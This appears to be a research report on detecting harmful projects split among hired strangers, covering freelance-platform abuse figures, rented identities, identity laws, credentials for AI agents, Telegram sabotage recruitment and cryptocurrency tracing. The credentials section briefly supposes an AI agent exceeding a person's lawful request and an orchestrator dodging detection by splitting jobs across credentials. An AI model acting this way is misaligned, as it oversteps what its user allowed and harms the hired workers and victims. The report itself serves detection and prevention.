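The most useful figures here come from Malt, a European freelance marketplace, because it counts requesters and workers separately. In 2025 Malt suspended 525 requesters and three workers for scams. It suspended 1,299 requesters and 16 workers for breaking its terms in other ways. Malt doesn't give the number of accounts of each kind, and it may have turned away dishonest workers before they could do anything wrong. Still, suspending 175 times as many requesters as workers for scams suggests that requesters are not the safer group.

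Upwork's figures also suggest a large problem with requesters. Its users published more than two million job posts in 2025, and its systems stopped about 553,600 potential scam jobs before anyone saw them. Language models trained on the company's policies scan every new post and found nearly 40,000 violations that other models and user reports had missed. Offers from malicious requester accounts fell by more than 91% from the year before.

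These numbers suggest that Upwork has become good at stopping scams against workers, which are so common that its models have hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. But a project that harms someone outside the platform through jobs that pay properly and look normal would give the models almost nothing to learn from.

An earlier Upwork report gives a figure close to a measure of recall. Upwork says that in 2024 its automated systems had already detected 87% of the job posts that users reported and staff acted on. This is a fair test of how well the systems find what users notice, but users mostly notice attempts to cheat them. A worker who merely found a job odd, as the Monroe decoys did, would have trouble choosing a category for the complaint.

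Precision is harder to work out. Upwork requires its automated models to reach a "sustained accuracy rate" of 95% before they can block an account permanently, but does not define accuracy. If it means precision, one permanent block in twenty may be a mistake. If it means the share of all decisions that are correct, the threshold is nearly useless for rare harms, because a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate when one post in a thousand is harmful.

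Appeals give a rough idea of how often Upwork suspends people by mistake. In 2024, users appealed 9,894 permanent suspensions and Upwork reversed 4,054 of them, or 41%. The error rate among all suspensions is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Still, Upwork had to restore thousands of accounts, even though the violations it was looking for are common on its platform.

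Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* is less informative. It lists 845,361 users blocked for "account violations" between February 17 and December 31, 2024, but doesn't show how many were requesters or how many had opened duplicate accounts. European authorities seldom order these companies to provide information about users. Fiverr's report lists eleven such orders, nine of them about scams or fraud, which the company took a median of seven days to answer. Upwork and Malt received none in 2025.

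### Older studies of abusive jobs

Researchers measured abuse on these marketplaces long before AI agents could use them. For *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. The only identity check at the time was a working email address. They read a random sample of 2,000 and classed 29.2% as "dirty," 65.4% as legitimate and the rest as unclear.

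"Dirty" meant abuse of web services. The largest group, about a third of the total, was requests for articles written to attract search engines, which are more a nuisance than a danger. Other jobs were for accounts in bulk, solutions to the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or friends on social networks. The study also gives reason to doubt phone checks, because a buyer could get a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts for $300, or 30 cents each.

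Ten years later, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission studied three smaller sites, JobBoy, Microworkers and Minijobz. For *Bad Job* (2021), they recorded 2,609 campaigns, each a task that a requester wants many people to do, between February 19 and March 19, 2020. The most common kind, with 1,526 campaigns, tried to influence search results. Activity on social media was the aim of 1,300, and many campaigns sought both. Another 50 campaigns paid workers to create online accounts and hand them over. The researchers did not calculate an overall share of abusive campaigns because the purpose of many was unclear. They left out four sites that blocked automated collection, which may have skewed the sample.

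One requester had posted 1,033 of the 2,382 campaigns on Microworkers, many of them small variations on one another. Yeung and colleagues recommend that platforms regularly inspect their largest requesters and clusters of similar campaigns. These inspections would take little effort and would easily catch that requester, because all 1,033 campaigns carried the same user ID.

Both studies show that a large minority of the work can be abusive when requesters are nearly anonymous and nobody reads the posts. The February 2026 posts on RentAHuman fit that pattern. Neither study is a guide to current rates, because Mechanical Turk is gone, Upwork now screens every post, and requesters can now do less on the larger sites with only an email address. The studies also counted different things, so comparing their results would not show a trend.

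### North Korean workers and rented identities

Even if platforms asked every requester for a passport, a requester could submit someone else's. The best evidence of this comes from workers rather than requesters. North Korea sends IT specialists abroad, or has them work from home, to take remote jobs under other people's names and pass most of the pay to the government.

In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept laptops at home for such workers, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In November 2025 the department announced that five more people had pleaded guilty in schemes that affected more than 136 US companies.

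One of the five, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko, supplied accounts on three US freelance platforms and, by the Justice Department's count, managed as many as 871 identities. He received a five-year prison sentence in February 2026. Some of the people behind such identities are victims of theft, while others rent out their names.

A document check has a reasonable chance of stopping someone who has only a stolen scan, particularly if the platform also requires a live selfie. It is much weaker against someone who willingly lends their identity, because that person has the right face and passport and can pass every step honestly before somebody else takes over the account.

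Platforms usually detect rented accounts by how people use them. In May 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI advised freelance platforms to look for several accounts logging in from one internet address and for the same document templates used under different names. Both checks are forms of account linking, and they work even when every identity document is genuine.

A link check would have much less data on a requester than on an IT worker, because a requester may need an account for only one afternoon, while an IT worker keeps one for months and leaves a long record of logins, messages and payments. But requesters have had little reason to rent identities so far, because most platforms have not asked them for identification.

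### Whom the traceability laws cover

Laws in Europe and the United States already require some online platforms to identify their users, but these laws were written with sellers in mind.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders. A trader is anyone acting for purposes of their trade, business, craft or profession. Before a trader can offer goods or services to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and any trade register entry, along with a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must also make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. Small platforms are exempt.

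Article 30 does not cover a person who hires help, because they are buying a service. It also seems not to cover a company that posts a task, because although the company is a trader in general, it isn't offering anything to consumers when it hires a courier. Not every worker is covered either. According to Fiverr's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview*, only workers who are traders have to go through the verification. Workers who say that Fiverr is a sideline need only a phone number and a security question to finish that step, according to Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information*.

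The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, is narrower. It requires online marketplaces to verify the identity, tax number and bank account of "high-volume" sellers, meaning those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new or unused consumer products within twelve months. Congress passed it out of concern about stolen and counterfeit goods. The law doesn't cover services or buyers, so it doesn't apply to requesters on labor marketplaces, who are buying services.

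The EU Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers labor platforms but does not require them to identify requesters. It makes it easier for workers to claim employee status and gives them rights against automated decisions. It also limits detection on the worker's side, because platforms may not identify a worker by searching a database of faces or other biometric data, though they may still compare a worker's face with that worker's own ID.

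Another provision, which requires platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately, could incidentally help with detection. Five strangers with jobs at the same park might then compare what they had been asked to do, as the Monroe decoys did. They would first need a reason to find each other, though, and the platform is not allowed to read their messages.

Lawmakers could extend Article 30 to requesters, perhaps only to those who hire often or hire for in-person work. A volume threshold like the one in the INFORM Act would be a poor fit because it would cover an events company with hundreds of bookings but miss someone organizing a harmful project with five.

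### Credentials that tie an agent to a person

An AI agent has no identity documents, so several proposals would have it carry proof of who is responsible for it. Taskrabbit's terms similarly make a requester legally responsible for everything done by a person they authorize to book a task. The clause does not mention software, and it is of little use if the requester gave a false name.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, with attached information that could help an investigator find out whom to contact after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes how an agent could be linked to a person, using extensions of the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. The person first proves who they are to an identity provider, then signs a digital statement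 that a particular agent may act for them within limits, for example by hiring a photographer for up to $200. A marketplace would check the provider's signature and the person's before accepting the agent's post.

Payment companies have instead built their checks around the card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and merchants can check the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the same year, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for a card number. Both companies designed their systems for shopping, but a labor marketplace could use them too. The marketplace would learn that a known agent was spending a real cardholder's money, and the bank would know the cardholder's name.

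AI developers can also verify the identity of the people using their models. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes checks in which some Claude users may have to show a physical photo ID and take a live selfie. A marketplace where Claude posts a task does not automatically receive the results of these checks.

Such credentials would probably work best when the user means no harm. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent exceeds a person's lawful request. That person has no reason to hide, so all the agent's jobs would carry the same credential, and a link check could connect them immediately. A user who plans the harm can divide the jobs among several people's credentials, or avoid the credential by having software pose as a human and fill in the ordinary web form. To prevent the latter, marketplaces would have to require something comparable from human requesters.

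Privacy is the most serious objection. A credential that shows its owner's name on every errand would create a record of when people hire cleaners, carers or movers, and identity documents are attractive to thieves. Upwork deletes its copy of a government ID after 30 days, but its verification contractor keeps ID images for up to a year and selfies for up to three years. Supporters of agent credentials reply that the marketplace doesn't need to see the name, because the identity provider could confirm that the agent acts for a verified person and reveal who that person is only under a legal order.

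A credential that shows a different code to each platform protects people from being tracked across sites, but it also prevents anyone from seeing that jobs on five sites have the same requester. Showing the same code everywhere would reveal the shared requester but make tracking possible again. A code that stays the same within each platform but changes between platforms would leave cross-platform projects about as hard to detect as they are now, though it seems like a reasonable compromise.

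Other critics worry that identity checks would exclude people who have no accepted document, bank card or smartphone. RentAHuman's decision to turn away the Iranian lawyer shows how bluntly a platform can apply such filters. Platforms could accept several kinds of proof and require it only for riskier tasks, such as work at a stranger's address. But the jobs in a divided project look harmless one at a time, so a rule that exempts low-risk tasks would exempt many of those jobs.

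Finally, criminals can steal or rent credentials, as the North Korean cases show. Unlike a scanned passport, a stolen credential can be cancelled by its issuer once the owner complains, but a willing lender won't complain. Renting still costs money and creates witnesses. An orchestrator who uses one rented credential for every job links those jobs together, while one who rents five must deal with five people, any of whom may later talk to the police.

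## Sabotage jobs advertised in Telegram job chats

Much of the hiring for sabotage in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe happens on the messaging app Telegram, not on labor marketplaces. Ukraine and several other European governments say Russian intelligence services are responsible. The campaign is the closest real example of an orchestrator handing parts of harmful projects to strangers. Unlike the decoys in Monroe, most of these strangers learn early that the work is illegal.

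### From advertisement to payment

Recruitment often starts with an ad in a public chat for job seekers. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026), a shortened version of an investigation by the independent outlet Vot Tak, quotes ads for "simple technical work" with flexible hours and reliable pay. An intermediary account, not the recruiter, posts the ad, which names a second account to contact. The conversation then moves to a private chat.

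Recruiters quickly drop the pretense of legal work once someone contacts them. When a Vot Tak reporter wrote to a contact called Jan Pol, the contact admitted in the first reply that the work was illegal, then sent a price list for arson. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* describes a similar exchange, in which one account immediately offered reporters money for arson and sent them to another account for the details.

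The first task may be a test. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), by a network of investigative journalists, describes a recruiter who wanted a video of a practice run before assigning a mission. The recruit then films the real job, sends the video as proof and is paid afterwards, usually in cryptocurrency.

A Ukrainian teenager whom the BBC calls Vlad posted on Telegram that he wanted remote work, and a man calling himself Roman replied within half an hour. Roman first sent him to collect a grenade, which wasn't there, and paid him $30 anyway. Roman then had him burn a van belonging to a conscription center, but paid only about $100 of the promised $1,500. He said he would pay the rest if Vlad planted a bomb in another van. In July 2025 Vlad traveled 500 miles to do so, but Ukraine's security service, the SBU, was watching him and foiled the attack.

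Recruiters promise to pay into a cryptocurrency wallet or onto a bank card, so Telegram, unlike RentAHuman, may have no record of the payment.

Researchers call such recruits "disposable agents." *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which the British defense think tank RUSI based on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, describes a move away from trained intelligence officers after European governments expelled Russian diplomats. Handlers, who give the recruits instructions, now hire strangers online, often for a single day. Workshop participants who had posed as applicants could choose from a list of tasks after sending only a passport copy or a few personal details, which nobody verified. Handlers lose little when the police arrest a recruit, and they often don't pay the promised sum.

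The arrangement also makes the larger operation hard to see in court. According to RUSI, prosecutors often charge a recruit only with the visible offense, such as arson or vandalism.

Some of the tasks that Vot Tak's reporters received look like parts of larger projects. Jan Pol offered $500 for video proof that drones were taking off from Lithuania to attack Russia. Four days later, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was planning such attacks from the Baltic states. The timing may be a coincidence, but the video would have been useful propaganda. Another recruiter already had a video of the office in Riga that he wanted burned, which suggests that a different worker had scouted it.

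### Two recruits and one handler in Kamianets-Podilskyi

A bombing in western Ukraine shows the division of work more clearly. On February 5, 2025, a parcel exploded near an army recruitment center in Kamianets-Podilskyi. The SBU (SSU in its English statement) says that two recruits acted separately under one Russian handler. A Telegram channel offering "easy" money had drawn both in.

According to the SBU, a 17-year-old student made the bomb, hid it and sent the location to the handler. The handler forwarded it to the second recruit, a local man with a drug addiction, who collected the bomb and was supposed to take it to the recruitment center as a parcel. But he realized the handler might want to kill him as a witness, so he ordered a courier from a delivery service. The explosion killed the courier and injured eight people. Police and the SBU detained both recruits within a day.

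New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* gives a slightly different account, in which a man brought the package to soldiers at a checkpoint and the blast killed him and injured four others. The magazine does not mention a courier, but the man could have been the courier, in which case the accounts differ mainly on the number of injured.

The student knew that he was making a bomb but may not have known where it would go. The second recruit knew the destination, and his fear suggests that he had a good idea of what he was carrying. Nothing in the SBU's account suggests that either recruit knew who the other was. The courier presumably knew nothing and never dealt with the handler. The second recruit requested that delivery, so checking only the handler's contacts would not have found the courier.

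Several records could have joined the parts:

| Record | Who would hold it | What it could connect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with the handler | Telegram and the recruits' phones | Both recruits, if the handler used one account |
| Location of the hiding place | Telegram, in two separate chats | Both recruits, even if the handler used two accounts |
| Movements of the recruits' phones | Mobile operators | Both recruits, through visits to the same spot |
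| Delivery order | Delivery service | The second recruit, the courier and the target |

The investigators found evidence of contact with Russian intelligence on the phones they seized. Before the explosion, nobody had much reason to connect these records. The delivery service handled one parcel for a military office, which probably receives many. Telegram was in a better position to notice a link, because the same location had passed through two private chats. But searching for shared locations would mean examining everyone's private messages, and innocent people often forward locations too. For example, the relatives planning the birthday party would have sent the bandstand's location to all five workers.

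### Who knew and who did not

Most of the recruits in these cases knew they were committing a crime. On May 4, 2026, a court in Cherkasy sentenced two men to 15 years in prison for burning a railway relay station and two vehicles belonging to soldiers. They had found the work in Telegram job chats and filmed both attacks for their handlers, LRT reports.

Some recruits knew about the crime but not about the danger to themselves. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old and badly injured a 15-year-old as they carried it toward the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk. The SBU claims Russian handlers have detonated such devices knowing the recruits would die. Others acted under threat. According to New Lines Magazine, a 14-year-old in Ternopil refused a job until the recruiters hacked her phone and blackmailed her.

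Fully deceived carriers seem to be less common. On February 14, 2025, a 42-year-old woman carried a bag to a group of soldiers in Mykolaiv, believing it held a large amount of money. New Lines Magazine reports that it held a bomb, which killed her and three of the soldiers. A group of teenagers had prepared the bomb on instructions from their handlers. The work was divided much as in Kamianets-Podilskyi, except that the carrier the handlers chose did not know she had a bomb. RUSI also mentions Ukrainians in other European countries who did not understand what their tasks really were, but gives no number.

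The difference affects what a platform could find. A moderator who answered Jan Pol's ad would have received a confession in the first reply, but one who read the messages to the woman in Mykolaiv might have found only an odd request to deliver money, which could have many explanations.

### What more than 20 million ads have in common

Vot Tak counted more than 20 million Telegram job ads that it says concealed offers of sabotage in Ukraine. The ads were posted between January 1 and June 1, 2026, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*. The figures came from TGStat, which indexes public Telegram channels and chats. Nearly 12.6 million of the posts were in Russian-language chats and more than 8.8 million were in Ukrainian-language ones, a combined average of about 140,000 a day.

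The total is the number of posts, not of separate jobs or recruiters, so an ad that appears in a hundred chats is counted a hundred times. It also depends on which wordings the reporters searched for. They contacted only a few of the recruiters, so some of the posts may have advertised other scams or real jobs.

The ads are easy to link because each must name a contact who will answer. On May 12, about 10,000 nearly identical ads named Jan Pol as the contact. Many accounts posted such ads, often for only a few days before disappearing, but if posts were grouped by contact, a moderator would have only one account to check for those 10,000 ads. If every recruiter had been as busy as Jan Pol was that day, about 14 contacts would account for the daily average of 140,000 posts.

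A real employment agency may also post thousands of similar ads, so this rule would produce false positives. But a moderator could identify many of them by replying to the ad, as the reporters did. Telegram also doesn't need proof of sabotage to act, because its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* bans spam, and 10,000 copies of one ad in a day are probably spam.

Vot Tak also examined several dozen of the accounts that posted the ads. More than 80% had phone numbers from India, Iran or Arab countries, and none had a Ukrainian number. The sample is small and probably not random. A foreign number alone is weak evidence, since millions of Ukrainians live abroad, though few of them are likely to have an Indian or Iranian number.

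A sudden change in an account is better evidence. An account named Ostap Solohubov posted hundreds of ads in Ukrainian, but it had an Iranian phone number and dozens of photographs of what appeared to be an Iranian family. The Ukrainian name first appeared on March 27, 2026, shortly before the ads began. Jan Pol's account had an Afghan phone number, and its last posts in Persian were from October 2019.

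Such accounts probably come from a trade in old ones. A user called Partizan told Vot Tak that the country didn't matter as long as an account was at least ten years old. About 1.9 million posts offering to buy accounts or promising easy money named Partizan as the contact. Checking requesters by treating old accounts as trustworthy would therefore be misleading here. The evidence is in how the account's use changes, as with the identities that North Korean IT workers rented. The trade itself can also be traced, because all 1.9 million posts name the same buyer.

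All this links ads to recruiters, but it doesn't show which jobs belong to the same project. Thousands of people see the same ad, and the handler gives out the jobs in private, telling one person to hide a parcel and another to collect it. Two people who answer Jan Pol may receive unrelated jobs. Linking ads in bulk could still have led to the removal of the public ads through which many recruits and handlers first met.

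### Recruits, crimes and convictions

Most figures on the scale of the campaign come from Ukrainian authorities, who are a party to the war. The newest are in InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from November 30. The main outside count is in *Behind the lines* (2025) by ACLED, an organization that records political violence worldwide. The count covers physical damage and foiled attempts, but most of its Ukrainian reports repeat police and security service announcements.

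| Origin of figure | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, in BBC (November 2025) | Previous two years | More than 800 recruits, 240 of them minors |
| SBU, in LRT (July 2026) | Since 2023 | More than 1,400 crimes, about 800 of them in 2025 |
| SBU, in InternetUA (November 2026) | 2024–2026 | 365 minors, almost 26.4% of all recruits |
| Prosecutors, in InternetUA (November 2026) | Since the full-scale invasion | 45 minors under suspicion, 23 of them convicted |
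| Court verdicts, counted by Vot Tak | January 1 to June 1, 2026 | 25 convictions for sabotage and 22 for terrorism |
| ACLED (November 2025) | The war until then | About 400 incidents, two-thirds by local recruits |

The SBU's latest percentage implies about 1,380 recruits in total. The number of minors has risen by about half in a year, although their share of all recruits has fallen from roughly 30%. The SBU counts 365 recruited minors, but prosecutors have named only 45 as suspects. Children under 14 cannot face charges, and the two offices may define recruitment differently, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

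Vot Tak found that 19 of the 25 sabotage convictions and 14 of the 22 terrorism convictions (64%) involved recruitment on Telegram. In RBC-Ukraine's *Нацполіція назвала топ-месенджер терористів в Україні*, Andriy Nebytov, a deputy head of Ukraine's National Police, attributes 82% of solved terrorist attacks to people recruited on Telegram. Neither source covers unsolved attacks, and police may find Telegram cases easier to solve because a recruit's phone often contains the instructions.

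There are far fewer crimes than ads. If crimes continued at the 2025 rate, there were about 330 in the first five months of 2026, or about one for every 60,000 posts. Even the person behind Jan Pol claimed to receive only 100 to 150 messages a day.

The campaign elsewhere in Europe is smaller but continuing. In February 2026, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), added 41 incidents to the centre's earlier list, some from before summer 2025. Vot Tak also noticed recruiters becoming more interested in the rest of Europe. In autumn 2025 only one of four recruiters would pay for sabotage outside Ukraine, but by May 2026 the standard price list mentioned operations in Europe.

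### Russia's reply and the recruits deceived there

The Russian embassy in London rejected the SBU's allegations, telling the BBC that recruiting civilians, including children, for arson and bombings had become "a trademark of the Ukrainian special services." The BBC could not independently verify that the Russian state was behind the recruitment in Ukraine. Courts and governments elsewhere have gone further in blaming Russia. According to RUSI, investigators linked Russia's secret services to attacks in Poland and Lithuania for which courts convicted four people in October 2025.

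The counter-accusation has some support. ACLED says that Ukraine was the first to recruit local people this way and that Russia appears to have copied the method. It recorded about 40 arson attacks on Russian enlistment offices between May and December 2023. In about half of them, recruiters contacted the arsonists by phone or online and either promised them money or first swindled them out of their savings.

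A larger wave of more than 50 incidents came in late December 2024. It included 23 attempts to burn cash machines or bank branches and 11 arson attacks on police vehicles. Older people tricked by scammers carried out most of the incidents. ACLED's evidence supports the claim that recruiters deceived people inside Russia, but is much weaker on whether Ukrainian officials directed each scam.

Russia's security service, the FSB, said in October 2026 that it had detained 56 Russians since July 2025 for crimes committed under pressure from Ukrainian security services, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Recruited via Telegram* (2026). The FSB said all 56 had used a dating service called Dayvinchik. In July it had already accused Ukrainian agents of recruiting young Russians through Telegram channels and a popular dating bot, according to Ynet's *Russia names Telegram founder Pavel Durov wanted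 terrorist* (2026).

At the same time, Russia put Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, on an international wanted list for "complicity in terrorism," partly because he had failed to remove prohibited content. Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia issues international wanted notice for Telegram chief Durov* notes that Moscow often brings terrorism charges against political enemies and has long pressed Durov to hand over user data. Still, both sides in the war now accuse Telegram of letting the other side recruit saboteurs.

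### What Telegram removes and discloses

Telegram removed only a few of the recruitment channels, accounts, chats and bots that BBC reporters notified it about, although it told the BBC that it removes calls to violence or destruction as soon as it discovers them. An account that had directly offered the reporters money for arson was still active when they published, and one of the channels left up had gained more than 750 subscribers.

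Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026). That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show what share of sabotage ads Telegram removes. According to its guide, Telegram moderates public content with AI, human staff and user reports. A person who reports illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act must give a name and contact details, which may discourage someone who has just turned down an arson job.

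How much Telegram must disclose depends partly on how many users it has. The Digital Services Act places stricter duties, including risk management and audits, on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Telegram claimed 41 million for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). RUSI cites experts who put the true figure closer to 75 million.

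EU officials doubted the number too. heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram* reports that the Commission was looking at how Telegram counted its users, and PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count* adds that the Commission's research center was making its own calculation. Part of the dispute may be about whom to count, since Telegram argues that only some "non-essential elements" of its service are online platforms under the act. That could exclude people who use Telegram only for private messages from the count.

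Telegram has since become less precise about its user numbers, saying in its guide only that those parts of the service had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users as of August 2025, although the act requires companies to publish user numbers every six months, as the European Commission explained in an answer to the European Parliament. By November 6, 2026, the Commission had still not put Telegram on its list of very large platforms, though it had added WhatsApp, another messaging service, in January. For now Belgium supervises Telegram, because the company's legal representative is there.

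Nebytov, of Ukraine's police, told RBC-Ukraine that ending Telegram users' anonymity would be more effective than blocking the app completely, which would only gain some time because Russian intelligence would adapt. Identifying users would probably make recruiters easier to find, but only if Telegram checked identities again when an account changed hands. Otherwise the police might trace ads to an account's previous owners, such as the family in Iran in the case of Ostap Solohubov's ads.

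## Tracing cryptocurrency payments to recruited saboteurs

The strangers whom handlers recruit through Telegram usually expect payment in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrency payments leave a permanent public record. Anyone who knows a recruit's payment address can look up which address sent the money and which other addresses it paid. This could link workers who have never met and whose jobs have nothing in common. But the record contains addresses rather than names, and investigators usually examine it only after an arrest.

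### Following money on a public ledger

A *blockchain* is a ledger of transactions, usually public, that a network of computers maintains. An address on it works much like a bank account number, according to a cryptocurrency guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A *wallet* holds the secret keys for spending from one or more addresses. People can get a wallet from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and is supposed to check its customers' identities, or create one with a phone app that doesn't ask for a name.

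*Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes how each Bitcoin transaction spends money received in earlier transactions and sends it on to one or more addresses. To trace a worker's payment backward, an analyst looks up the transactions that supplied the money, then the transactions that supplied those, and so on. An *upstream wallet* is one whose money reaches the worker through one or more intermediate addresses.

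One person may control hundreds of addresses, so analysts also try to group them. Their main tool is the *common-input heuristic*, which *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the assumption that one party controls every address that pays into the same transaction. The reasoning is that spending from an address requires its secret key, which people seldom share.

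Suppose a requester pays a photographer on Monday and a driver on Thursday, 0.006 bitcoin each:

| Day | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.003 from address A, 0.004 from address B | 0.006 to the photographer, 0.0009 to address C, 0.0001 in fees |
| Thursday | 0.0009 from address C, 0.0052 from address D | 0.006 to the driver, 0.0001 in fees |

The common-input heuristic links A with B and C with D, but it doesn't link the two pairs. A Bitcoin payment usually spends more than the price, and the change goes back to the sender, often at a new address. To link the pairs, the analyst has to recognize that C received the change from Monday's payment. If it did, one requester controls all four addresses and hired both workers. An analyst who mistakes the photographer's address for the change address will group the photographer with the requester.

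The common-input heuristic fails when several people build a transaction together, as some Bitcoin users do for privacy. An analyst who applies it anyway will treat them all as one person and merge all the addresses already grouped with each of them. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such mistakes could lead to false convictions.

Investigators can correctly group addresses by who holds their keys and still wrongly link two payments to the same person. An exchange holds the keys for thousands of customers, so two workers who received money from the same exchange may have been paid by two unconnected people.

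The heuristic also works only on ledgers built like Bitcoin's. Many recruits receive USDT (tether), which, like USDC, is a *stablecoin* tied to the US dollar. USDT mostly moves on ledgers where an ordinary transfer has just one sending address, so analysts have no common inputs to compare. They must rely on direct payments between addresses instead.

### How often the groups are right

*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the common-input heuristic against records that European cryptocurrency companies were legally required to supply. Among the addresses in those records, the heuristic never grouped addresses from different companies, and it found 71% of the pairs that belonged together. But its groups also included many addresses that were not in the records. Measured over whole groups, precision was only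 0.36 and recall 0.44, and for some companies the method failed almost completely.

Commercial tools seem to make fewer false links. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared data from Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, with the records of three criminal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's attributions were false positives, but Thomson Reuters reports that the company found only 25%, 79% and 95% of the services' addresses. A link in such a tool is therefore fairly good evidence, but the absence of a link means little.

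Critics object that tracing companies already knew these three services well, so the test provides little evidence about new ones. Their commentary, which the exchange MEXC reposted as *Hazy Transparency* (2026), reports a harsher test using transactions from Tornado Cash, a *mixer* (a service that pools its users' money so that outsiders cannot match deposits with withdrawals). The critics rewrote the transactions in Bitcoin's format and applied the common-input heuristic. In all ten sets, the heuristic wrongly flagged at least 7% of harmless addresses and missed at least 18% of the addresses it should have found. But the critics chose a service for which they knew the heuristic's assumption was false, so these error rates provide little evidence about ordinary payments.

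The dispute also came up in the trial of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer, where the defense relied on an expert from a rival tracing company who called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable." The expert also pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry, according to Fortune (2024). The jury convicted the operator anyway. An appeals court heard the case in May 2026 and seemed undecided, according to Dreid's *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* (2026).

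### Two payments to Laken Pavan

Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian, traveled to Russian-occupied Donetsk in April 2024 and tried to join the Russian army. He later told Polish prosecutors that officers of Russia's FSB had detained him there, threatened to kill him and recruited him to travel around Europe taking photographs. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy*, a 2025 Reuters investigation by Saito, Koper and colleagues, reconstructed the case from more than 1,400 pages of court documents. These included over 300 messages between Pavan and his handler, whom he knew only as Slon ("elephant").

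By May 20, Pavan was in Copenhagen and running out of money. Slon sent him about $130 in bitcoin that day and more the next. Reuters puts the total at more than $500, while Global Ledger's *Crypto Clues in the Teen Spy Case* puts it at about $600. Pavan couldn't find a bitcoin cash machine in Denmark, so he flew to Warsaw, where he expected to change the money more easily. A day or two later, drunk and frightened, he asked a hotel receptionist to call the police. He pleaded guilty to helping Russian intelligence and received a 20-month sentence, though the court documents do not indicate that he passed on anything sensitive.

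The documents listed the wallet addresses, and Reuters asked two companies that sell tracing services, Global Ledger and Recoveris, to trace the payments backward. Both had a commercial interest in an impressive result, but they reached the same upstream wallet, and Reuters confirmed the path.

| Steps back from Pavan | What the analysts found | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two wallets that paid him directly | Slon, according to Pavan |
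| Two | Two intermediate wallets that had sent Slon's wallets similar amounts | Unknown |
| Three | One large wallet, created in June 2022, that had moved over $600 million | Unknown |
| Further back | A mining pool and a company that provides wallets to other businesses | Known companies, but not whose money it was |

Slon's messages to Pavan support part of this path. Before each payment, Slon said he first had to top up his own account, which fits the transfers from the intermediate wallets.

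The evidence is much weaker on who owned the large wallet. Global Ledger flagged it as "potentially controlled by the FSB" but could not confirm this. Elsewhere in the same account, however, the company calls it "FSB-linked". Some of the wallet's money went to Garantex, a Russian exchange under US and European sanctions. Recoveris noticed that wallets in the chain sent money during Moscow business hours, but this doesn't distinguish Moscow from Kyiv or Istanbul, which share its time in May.

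Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau, told Reuters that such a pattern is only a clue, like a knife at a crime scene that may be the type the suspect uses but has no fingerprints on it.

The wallet's size is another reason for doubt. It moved an average of about $550,000 a day for three years, and Pavan's payments were roughly a millionth of the total. A broker or exchange could easily have a wallet like this, and Slon or a colleague may have bought bitcoin there. If so, bitcoin from thousands of people who have nothing to do with Russian intelligence would also trace back to this wallet.

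Another deposit shows how ordinary payments can look suspicious. On May 22 Pavan received about $74 that he said came from his mother. Global Ledger traced it through more than 15 wallets, saw "signs of deliberate obfuscation" and suggested that someone else might have sent it. But according to Reuters, Pavan had asked his mother for money. Global Ledger also offered another explanation, which seems much more likely, that the money came through a payment service that shares wallets among its customers.

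### Did the handlers use a mixer?

A RUSI workshop covered both Pavan's payments and the three-saboteur case below, and RUSI reports that neither involved mixers or privacy coins (cryptocurrencies designed to hide transactions). Global Ledger, however, describes "splitting" and "mixing" in Pavan's case and calls the pattern laundering.

The two accounts differ mostly because RUSI and Global Ledger use "mixing" differently. RUSI means using a service designed to prevent money from being traced. Global Ledger means that the money passed through wallets that also handled larger sums, which happens to almost every payment through an exchange. The two tracing companies could follow Pavan's money to a single source, which would have been much harder if it had gone through a working mixer.

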